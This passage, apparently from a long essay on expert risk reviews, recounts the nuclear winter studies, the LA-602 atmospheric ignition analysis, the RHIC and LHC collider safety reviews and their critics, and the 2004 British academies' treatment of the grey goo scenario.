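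In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate modellers whom the 1985 committee had thanked for their contributions, argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that TTAPS had overstated the cooling. In their three-dimensional simulations, the oceans kept the continents warmer and rain removed smoke sooner, so the cooling was milder and shorter. People began to call this result "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider considered a global apocalypse very improbable, but still thought the climatic effects could seriously damage agriculture far from the fighting.

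*Climate and Smoke*, the 1990 reply by Turco, Toon and the rest of the TTAPS group, acknowledged that researchers had revised many of the inputs but argued that the revisions had largely cancelled one another out. It also added severe ozone loss in the northern hemisphere to the list of effects.

The nuclear autumn criticism damaged TTAPS more than the 1985 committee's report, which had already described smaller effects near coasts and little cooling after a winter war. The committee's conclusion held up, but it would have been hard to refute because the committee's highest smoke estimate was more than 30 times its lowest.

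Later climate models gave the original hypothesis new support. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff calls a 2019 simulation by Coupe and colleagues a replay of TTAPS with modern models. The researchers assumed that a war between the United States and Russia put 150 teragrams of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere, and the cooling lasted for years because sunlight heated the soot and lifted it into the stratosphere, where no rain could remove it. Schiff also cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rising through the stratosphere in this way.

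These simulations answer the objection that the smoke would soon wash out, but only if enough soot rises high enough. The disagreement then moved from the atmosphere to the fires. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a smaller, regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to affect the climate for long. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the team had simulated an area with too little fuel.

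### The study of 2025

Congress ordered a new academy study in 2021. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that Congress asked about atmospheric effects other than fallout, for wars ranging from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, paid for the study. This time the National Academies committee also considered social and economic effects, from weeks to decades after a war.

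The committee organised the problem as a chain in which each stage supplies the input to the next. It began with four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges, which the National Academies intended as baselines for testing how sensitive the models were to their inputs. energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, lists two of the scenarios as involving 2,000 and 400 warheads, far fewer than the 25,000 in the 1985 review. The next stages were the fuel available to burn, the behaviour of the fires and the smoke they would emit. The committee then considered how high the plumes would rise, how the smoke would spread and react chemically, and what would happen to the climate, ecosystems and society.

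The committee found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage. According to the National Academies, its main recommendation was that US agencies support a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run the same case through different models. When groups choose their own war scenarios and smoke inputs, they can't tell which choice caused their results to differ. If two groups start with the same fuel and weather but one gets ten times as much soot in the stratosphere, they can trace the difference to how they modeled the fire or the plume.

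Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that committee members at the launch recommended paying less attention to extreme cases and more to what they called the "realm of possible outcomes". This is reasonable advice if it leads to more simulations with intermediate amounts of smoke, where the severity of the cooling is most uncertain. Dropping the extreme cases would be a mistake, since they could account for most of the expected deaths. The committee did not estimate a death toll, though other researchers have published figures of one to five billion.

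Between the two studies, knowledge improved most at the later stages of the chain. Modern models can simulate how smoke absorbs sunlight, changes the winds and rises as a result, which no three-dimensional model could fully do in 1985. Coupe and colleagues compared two differently designed models and found similar cooling from the same 150 teragrams of soot. Researchers also know more about how long the cooling would last. The 1985 committee mostly discussed weeks and months, but in current models it lasts years if the soot reaches the stratosphere.

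The earlier stages have improved much less. In 1985 SCOPE noted that most measurements of soot came from small laboratory fires, and questioned whether they applied to a burning city. Researchers still disagree about how much fuel modern cities contain, how much of it would burn, how much soot it would produce and how high the soot would rise. These are largely the uncertainties that Knox thought the 1985 committee had played down.

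More research cannot settle what kind of war would take place. The 1985 committee pointed out that the number of weapons, their targets and the time of year depend on decisions that people could make or change long after any prediction. In the committee's results, changing the time of year alone could change the temperature drop from as much as 25°C to almost nothing.

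## Igniting the atmosphere and destroying the Earth: the physics reviews

An earlier fear about nuclear weapons was that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, three years before the first test, physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that a fission explosion might be hot enough to make light atomic nuclei fuse, as they do in stars. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and released enough heat to make the nuclei around them fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

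Half a century later, physicists faced similar questions about particle colliders, which accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. In both cases physicists could calculate much more than the biologists at Asilomar could, and most of those who did the calculations worked for the project under review or in the same field.

### The energy balance in LA-602

Hans Bethe, who headed the wartime theory division at Los Alamos, said later that he had never believed in the danger. According to Philip Ball in Nautilus, Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculations. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known version of the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test, Trinity. It was a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, and outsiders could not check it until the government declassified it in 1973.

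A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how the three authors applied this to air. The reaction they feared most was the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times more than a chemical reaction between two atoms. The fragments share this energy with the nuclei and electrons around them. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, the energy escapes. The authors calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and took their ratio:

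safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, and that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it. In the more pessimistic of two calculations, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. Even then, the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 near 10 MeV (roughly 100 billion degrees), but never fell below 1.

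A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could heat a large volume of air that much. Wiescher and Langanke note that real explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, at which nitrogen nuclei very rarely get close enough to fuse. A far larger fireball would also lose energy faster, because X-rays would pick up more energy from the hot electrons on their way out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. They did not rule out that air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and they wanted more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk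 had been greater at Trinity, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but his point about extrapolation is right.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the missing measurements, without telling the experimenters why anyone wanted the data. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, Lawrence Livermore repeated the calculation by computer, and its director, Batzel (1975), called ignition "completely impossible" in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. The paper describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air whose nitrogen was far more reactive than real nitrogen. Fusion in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to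 the energy of the explosion. Fusion in a simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of heavy hydrogen added 0.006%.

### Compton's three in a million

A different version of this history includes a probability. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss Teller's idea with Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. (Ball gives the date as July 1943, but the Berkeley discussion that prompted the trip was in 1942.) In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the work if the calculated chance of destroying the world exceeded about three in a million, and the result was slightly lower.

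The physicist Adrian Kent looked for the source of this number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he pointed out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and nothing from which anyone could derive one. The safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, and a factor of 1.6 does not translate into any particular chance of disaster. Kent asked Bethe about the number through a colleague in 2000. Bethe thought the figure was far too large and guessed that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976 Bethe had already written that ignition was simply impossible, and so not a matter of probabilities.

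It is less clear whether Compton said it. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected Buck in print. Ball is more doubtful, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton may well have regarded three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, a value judgement that needs no calculation. But no known calculation supports the claim that the actual risk was just below that, so nobody should cite three in a million as the estimated risk of the Trinity test. The story remains popular, and some writers now want AI developers to calculate an equivalent figure for AI.

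In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that outsiders would find any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak. He feared a public reaction against science in general. The physicists who built the next generation of colliders had to respond to such objections from the public.

### The RHIC review of 1999

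The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei to recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. In 1999, shortly before it started up, Scientific American printed a letter from Walter Wagner asking whether it might make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law article, describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of producing strangelets. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers were more interested in the possibility he had raised.

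Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe, all of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Busza also led one of RHIC's experiments. The panel considered three scenarios.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and ordinary nuclei contain only the up and down kinds. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert any nucleus it touched and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Kent lists the conditions for this to happen: strange matter must be stable, negatively charged strangelets must last long enough to begin absorbing nuclei, and RHIC must be able to make them. The strangelets must then survive the collisions that slow them down, and keep absorbing nuclei without limit. Theorists expect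 any stable strangelet to be positively charged, in which case it would repel nuclei, which are also positive.

A microscopic black hole would form if a collision squeezed enough energy into a small enough space, and it might then swallow the matter around it. Under ordinary gravity, RHIC seemed to have no chance of producing one. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) puts the radius of such a black hole at 10⁻³⁴ femtometres, while a gold nucleus has a radius of about 7 femtometres.

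Vacuum decay is the most far-reaching of the three. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. If a collision pushed a tiny region into a lower state, that region would expand as a bubble, destroying the Earth and eventually much of the universe.

The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), concluded that "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" firmly excluded all three, and saw no reason to delay the machine. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) reached the same conclusion "beyond reasonable doubt" in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. They conceded that someone could always escape their argument by inventing a special hypothesis, for instance that strangelets stop growing just before they reach the mass of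 the Earth.

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and a sufficiently powerful collider might produce black holes. The reviewers of the next machine therefore could not simply reuse the old argument, although this didn't show that RHIC had been dangerous.

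### What cosmic rays have already tested

The next machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's management asked a safety study group for a report, and in 2003 the group found "no basis for any conceivable threat". As the machine neared completion, management commissioned an update from five physicists, published as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

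Their main argument was a natural-precedent argument, like the guess at Asilomar about bacteria that already exchange genes, except that here the authors could count the precedents. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with far more energy than any collider can provide. The LHC's design called for collisions between protons with a total energy of 14,000 GeV (billion electronvolts). When a cosmic-ray proton hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs more energy to produce an equally violent collision:

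E ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton) = 14,000² ÷ (2 × 0.94) ≈ 10⁸ GeV

About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and age (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was to see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its life. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, whose surface is 10,000 times larger, about a billion. Ellis and colleagues put the total for all the stars in the visible universe at 10³¹.

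The argument gets most of its strength from the Sun and other stars rather than the Earth. If the Earth's 100,000 programmes were a fair test, the rule used earlier for events that have never happened would limit the risk to about 3 in 100,000 per programme, at 95% confidence, which is still far too high when the Earth could be destroyed. Evidence from the Sun lowers the limit to 3 in a billion, and evidence from other stars lowers it much further.

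The natural collisions also have to resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, but their products move faster. At the LHC, two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a heavy new particle may emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, and whatever it produces continues at nearly the speed of light. An uncharged black hole made this way could pass straight through the Earth and leave no trace. The Earth's survival would then not be evidence that a slow black hole trapped by the Earth's gravity is harmless.

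### Why the argument needed dead stars

In 2008, the American physicist Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who wrote the LHC review with four others, studied this problem by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of burnt-out stars. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star packs more than that into one about 20 kilometres across. Such dense matter would stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If dangerous black holes could form at LHC energies, cosmic rays would have made them in these stars, and the black holes would have consumed the stars long ago in explosions visible from Earth. But astronomers see many white dwarfs and neutron stars that are very old.

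The LHC review combined this result with several other arguments. Each one matters only if the arguments above it fail.

| Suppose that | Reply in the 2008 review | What the reply depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions can make black holes | General relativity alone forbids it, but theories with extra dimensions might allow it | Which theory of gravity is right |
| Black holes form | They decay almost at once, through Hawking radiation or back into the kinds of particles that made them | Basic quantum theory (nobody has observed Hawking radiation) |
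| They are stable and electrically charged | Those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and Sun, without visible effect | How charged particles slow down in matter, which physicists have measured well |
| They are stable and neutral, and space-time has seven or more relevant dimensions | They grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years | Models of how black holes absorb matter |
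| They are stable and neutral, and space-time has five or six relevant dimensions | They would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that still exist | The same models, cosmic-ray rates and the ages of stars |

This case is stronger than a single calculation because a mistake about Hawking radiation, for example, would leave the astronomical evidence intact. The arguments are not fully independent, since the last two both use Giddings and Mangano's work on how black holes grow. Ellis and colleagues also noted that a black hole would tend to acquire a positive charge as it absorbed matter. The process that would neutralise it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so it would be hard to construct a theory in which black holes are both stable and neutral.

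The argument about vacuum decay does not depend on speed, because a bubble would expand whether or not the collision that started it was moving. A single event anywhere in a large part of the universe would therefore have been enough. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had made this argument in 1983.

Strangelets needed separate treatment because they might form in collisions between heavy nuclei, and a fast strangelet might break up before it could grow. The RHIC panel had pointed to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in those rays have struck iron in its surface for billions of years. To apply this to RHIC, the panel had to assume that iron collisions resemble gold collisions and that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive. Later RHIC experiments with copper, which is close to iron in mass, supported both assumptions. Dar and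 colleagues had avoided the assumption about speed by considering collisions in interstellar space. If strangelets made there lasted until stars formed, the stars would have collected them and exploded more often than astronomers observe.

By 2008 RHIC's own data supported another argument against strangelet production. Its collisions produced the mixture of particles expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, which is far too hot for a strangelet to hold together. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of the matter from which strangelets form, so the LHC should produce fewer strangelets than RHIC, where searches had found none. They added that the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would show whether the furnace model still worked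 there.

### Who checked the work

Five physicists wrote the 2008 review. Four worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at an institute in Moscow. CERN commissioned the review and ran the collider. Under the US academies' rules on conflicts of interest, the CERN staff could have served only if nobody else suitable was available. Kent, the best-known critic of the collider reviews, also thanked CERN for financial support, which suggests that the field is small.

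CERN had the review checked by its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists who advise its governing council. The committee asked five of its members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, to examine the review. They endorsed its conclusions, and so did the full committee. They were more independent than the review's authors and could follow the calculations. But they were still physicists assessing other physicists, and how much risk the public should bear was outside their expertise.

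Opponents also went to court. Wagner had tried to stop RHIC, and in March 2008 he and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii over the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September because US participation in the project was too limited for US environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the feared harm was speculative and the US government did not control the collider. In Europe, the European Court of Human Rights refused in 2008 to order a halt, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010. None of these courts held a full hearing on the physics, so their decisions add little to the evidence for safety.

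### Kent's 120 deaths

The sharpest dispute about RHIC was over whether the published upper bounds were low enough. Assuming ten years of operation, Dar and colleagues had put the probability of a rapid catastrophe below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The bound therefore allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not show that the risk was acceptable. The RHIC panel's weakest bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group that produced the lower of these bounds, told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". But this is the ordinary calculation of expected loss, and De Rújula did not explain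 in his answer why it should fail when the loss is very large.

Kent also found plainer errors. Dar and colleagues had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk equaled the bound of 2 in 100 million per decade, the Earth would probably be destroyed within those 50 million decades. In the first version of its paper, the RHIC panel had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error".

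Kent later suggested how the panel might have made this mistake. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Its survival is then little evidence against a risk of that size.

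After Kent's criticisms, the panel refined its calculations, which lowered the bounds about tenfold, and removed the reassuring descriptions. It now said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and it accepted that strangelets with particularly unlucky properties could invalidate all the bounds based on observation. Kent described several ways this could happen in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). The panel maintained that its theoretical arguments were sufficient alone. That was defensible, but the US government had approved the start-up partly on the basis of the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing readers to that version on its website.

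The best reply to the figure of 120, which Kent also made, is that it rests on an upper bound and not an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and according to accepted theory it is. Other defenders of the bounds compared them with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent answered that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He derived a much stricter standard from British policy on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing any risk above 1 in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would lower it to about 1 in 10²². A critic can fairly object that this standard leaves out the benefits of the research. But benefits can justify taking a risk without making it negligible,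 and the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible.

### Whether survival is evidence

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in Nature. Nobody could observe that the Earth had been destroyed. Even if planets were destroyed often, observers on the few that survived would look back on a long history without disaster, just as people on Earth do. The Earth's age is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same applies to vacuum decay, because nobody would have survived a bubble that reached the Earth.

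Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by considering when observers' planets are likely to have formed. Habitable planets began to form billions of years before the Earth did. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before there had been much time for a catastrophe to happen, and it would be surprising that the Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom used the estimated ages of planets to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

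This repairs part of the natural-precedent argument but requires new assumptions about how planets and observers are distributed. The objection is much weaker against the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. A distant white dwarf could explode without harming anyone on Earth, and astronomers would see the result. Giddings and Mangano needed these stars to address the problem of slow black holes, but the stars are also good evidence against Tegmark and Bostrom's objection.

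### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg developed their formula for flawed arguments, which appeared in the first section, largely with the LHC in mind. Suppose a review puts the risk at 1 in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and catastrophe would have a 1 in 10,000 chance if it were. The total is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 10 million

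Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a better calculation that gave 1 in a trillion would hardly change it.

An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to get a rough idea of how often arguments fail. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers' model wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The collider debate also contained errors. New theories overturned an assumption about black holes, the RHIC panel misjudged what its bounds meant, and Kent's paper mistakenly doubled one of the panel's figures, an error that wasn't corrected until 2015.

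The weak point of the example is the figure of 1 in 10,000, which a critic can raise or lower almost at will. A flawed argument for safety does not make disaster likely. If the work on white dwarfs contained a mistake, disaster would still require extra dimensions, stable black holes and a failure of the standard account of Hawking radiation. That is a good reason to choose a much smaller number for the LHC, but not to leave the term out, as a review does when it reports only the result of its calculation. The formula also creates a problem for Kent's standard of 1 in 10¹⁵, since no single human argument is reliable enough to demonstrate a risk that low.

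### The record of the LHC

The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 at half its design energy, and by 2022 it had reached 13,600 GeV, close to the planned 14,000. More than 10¹⁶ collisions have taken place in each of its two main detectors. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. Even if the risk over the whole period had been 1 in 1,000, which would have been intolerable, the Earth would most likely have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom also pointed out that only survivors can check the result.

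The LHC's measurements support the assumptions behind the 2008 review in a way that the mere absence of disaster could not. Searches have found no microscopic black holes, which rules out many of the versions of extra dimensions that would have produced them in large numbers. In the promised test of the furnace model, collisions between lead nuclei have produced particles in about the proportions the model predicts. These particles include light nuclei, which form in somewhat the same way as a strangelet would.

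They cannot exclude every slow catastrophe. In their analysis of RHIC, Dar and colleagues gave a separate, weaker bound of 2 in a million for a process that might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth. Anything that slow would have had no noticeable effect by now. For a stable black hole growing unseen inside the Earth, the evidence of safety still comes mainly from calculations of how fast it could grow and from the survival of old white dwarfs and neutron stars.

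## Grey goo: the British academies' report of 2004

The debate over grey goo was mostly about whether anyone could build the machine, whereas the physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider knew that it would work and had to show that its collisions were harmless. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering dealt with the question on one page at the back of a long report on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre).

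### Thirty-six doublings

The grey goo scenario comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the American engineer Eric Drexler. He proposed the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects, including copies of itself, by positioning atoms or molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description, in which a stubby arm about 100 atoms long follows instructions on a molecular tape. Conveyors bring the arm molecules, which bond to the unfinished object on contact. A fast enzyme (a protein that speeds up reactions in cells) can process almost a million molecules a second, so Drexler assumed the arm could add a million atoms a second.

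He then counted the parts. Each arm would contain about a million atoms and a simple computer about 100 million. The whole machine came to less than 150 million, which Drexler raised to a billion to allow for error. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. In ten hours a single machine would build 36 copies. But if every copy also builds copies, the population doubles 36 times:

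2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion

Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. If they kept doubling, they would outweigh the Earth within two days, so something would have to stop them first. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions, that an arm can place a million atoms a second with few mistakes and that raw materials never run short. Machines in a bottle of chemicals would stop when the chemicals ran out. In Drexler's worst case, they could survive outdoors and consume almost anything, like an omnivorous bacterium, and might reduce the living world to dust within days.

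Grey goo took up only two paragraphs and a footnote of the book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but an article in Omni magazine helped spread the idea the same year.

### How the scenario reached ministers

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in his April 2000 Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. That year the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation based in Canada, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology.

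In late April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology after reading an ETC Group report, and tabloids put grey goo on their front pages. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) describes the reaction, in which one member of parliament advised the Prince to stick to subjects like modern architecture. The Prince had reportedly asked the Royal Society to discuss the technology. A year later he wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe in the scenario. ETC Group was less worried about grey goo than about other risks, chiefly toxic nanoparticles and engineered organisms.

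Some eminent scientists took the idea seriously. Green Lib Dems' *Will grey goo take over the world?* reports that Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, wrote in a new book that grey goo would break no known physical law, though he qualified the statement.

Ministers also had reason to act because Britain had just been through a bitter public dispute over genetically modified crops, which had reached the public as finished products. When the academies' report came out, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, told The Register (2004) that debate on major technologies had to take place "upstream", meaning before the important decisions.

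### The study

Lord Sainsbury commissioned the study in June 2003. Under the terms of reference, the academies were to define the field, summarise what scientists knew, look ahead to future developments, with timescales where possible, and identify health, environmental, ethical and social issues that might need new regulation. The terms did not require a separate assessment of grey goo, but the academies could hardly ignore it, because fear of it had made the field famous.

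Ann Dowling, a mechanical engineer at Cambridge, chaired the working group, which was much broader than the Asilomar organising committee. Besides physical scientists, engineers and a specialist in occupational medicine, it included the social psychologist Nick Pidgeon, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and Deirdre Hutton, who chaired the National Consumer Council.

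The group took evidence from both sides of the argument about assemblers. Its witnesses included Drexler and his best-known critic, Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, which are football-shaped carbon molecules. It also heard from George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who thought cells were a better model for tiny machines than factories were.

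The academies also held a workshop for 42 scientists and engineers. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) records that many of them thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The working group concluded more cautiously in the end that it had heard no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the "foreseeable future". It explained its reasons in Annex D.

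### Thick fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known arguments in the annex were Smalley's, from a September 2001 article in Scientific American. A chemical reaction involves several atoms close together, and each affects the others. Smalley argued that a machine would need to hold every one of these atoms to control the reaction. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre across. This is the "thick fingers" problem (Smalley called them "fat"). The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom might bond to the finger holding it, so the machine could not release it.

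Drexler replied in April 2003 with an open letter, published online by the Foresight Institute, which he had founded. He wrote that assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, hold molecules where the right reaction is likely, without gripping each atom separately. An assembler would similarly carry a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot. Stickiness would then be useful, as long as the molecule bonded more strongly to the product than to the tool.

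In December 2003 the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter and three more as the *Drexler Smalley Debate*. Smalley now argued that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could make only the kinds of material that living things make. Drexler answered that assemblers would work without water, because machinery would bring the molecules together instead of leaving them to meet at random in a liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react as the builder wants, because the surrounding atoms also influence the result.

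Smalley's claim about water was too strong. Chemists carry out many controlled reactions without it, and some enzymes work in other solvents with only traces of water. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. Smalley's last objection was better, because Drexler had calculations for his reactions but nobody had demonstrated a set of them that could build a complex machine, let alone one that could build its own parts. The argument about fingers rules out a design that holds every atom separately, but not necessarily the kind of tool Drexler described.

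Drexler's supporters thought he had won. The New Atlantis (2004) stated that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. In Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Ralph Merkle counted eight letters from readers, of which five supported molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build large objects with machines that control where each chemical reaction takes place. Merkle was a long-standing advocate of the idea, and a count of letters is weak evidence about chemistry. Smalley had interests too, including a company that worked on carbon nanotubes. The Foresight Institute accused him of dismissing assemblers because Joy's essay threatened government funding.

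### Energy, jostling and the missing research

The working group also raised the problem of energy management. A machine that roams freely has to find fuel and get rid of waste heat. Freitas (2000) gives figures for this in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Building a kilogram of hard carbon machinery would use about 100 megajoules, while burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19, so the machines would have to burn at least five kilograms of wood for each kilogram they built. To copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, they would need about 200 megawatts per cubic metre of machinery, and living things typically manage no more than one. This is a good argument against very fast replicators, but a replicator that took a day to make each copy would need far less power and could still spread.

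Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them, is a problem for any design with precise moving parts. Just after the report appeared, Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, explained in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* that the parts of a tiny machine in water would constantly bend and flex, and that strong surface forces would tend to make them stick together. Living cells use both effects, because the jostling helps their soft molecules move and assemble themselves, whereas Drexler's rigid gears and bearings would have to resist them.

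Drexler had anticipated some of this in a 1992 technical book, which proposed stiff materials such as diamond and calculated how often random motion would cause errors. For one small force sensor, he put the chance of a wrong reading at 0.2% at room temperature and 16% at about 730°C. Random motion is therefore an engineering problem, and its severity depends on the design. Jones agreed that Drexler's approach probably broke no physical law, but he thought it the least likely to succeed because it worked against the physics of that scale and nobody had much experience with it.

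Another argument in the annex was that in some twenty years there had been no funded research on such machines and no experimental progress. This is weak evidence, because without funding one would expect no results even if the machine were possible. There had also been a little relevant progress. The ETC Group pointed to a Japanese team that in 2003 picked up and moved single atoms mechanically, without an electric current. This was an early step towards placing atoms with a tool, but still very far from a machine that copies itself.

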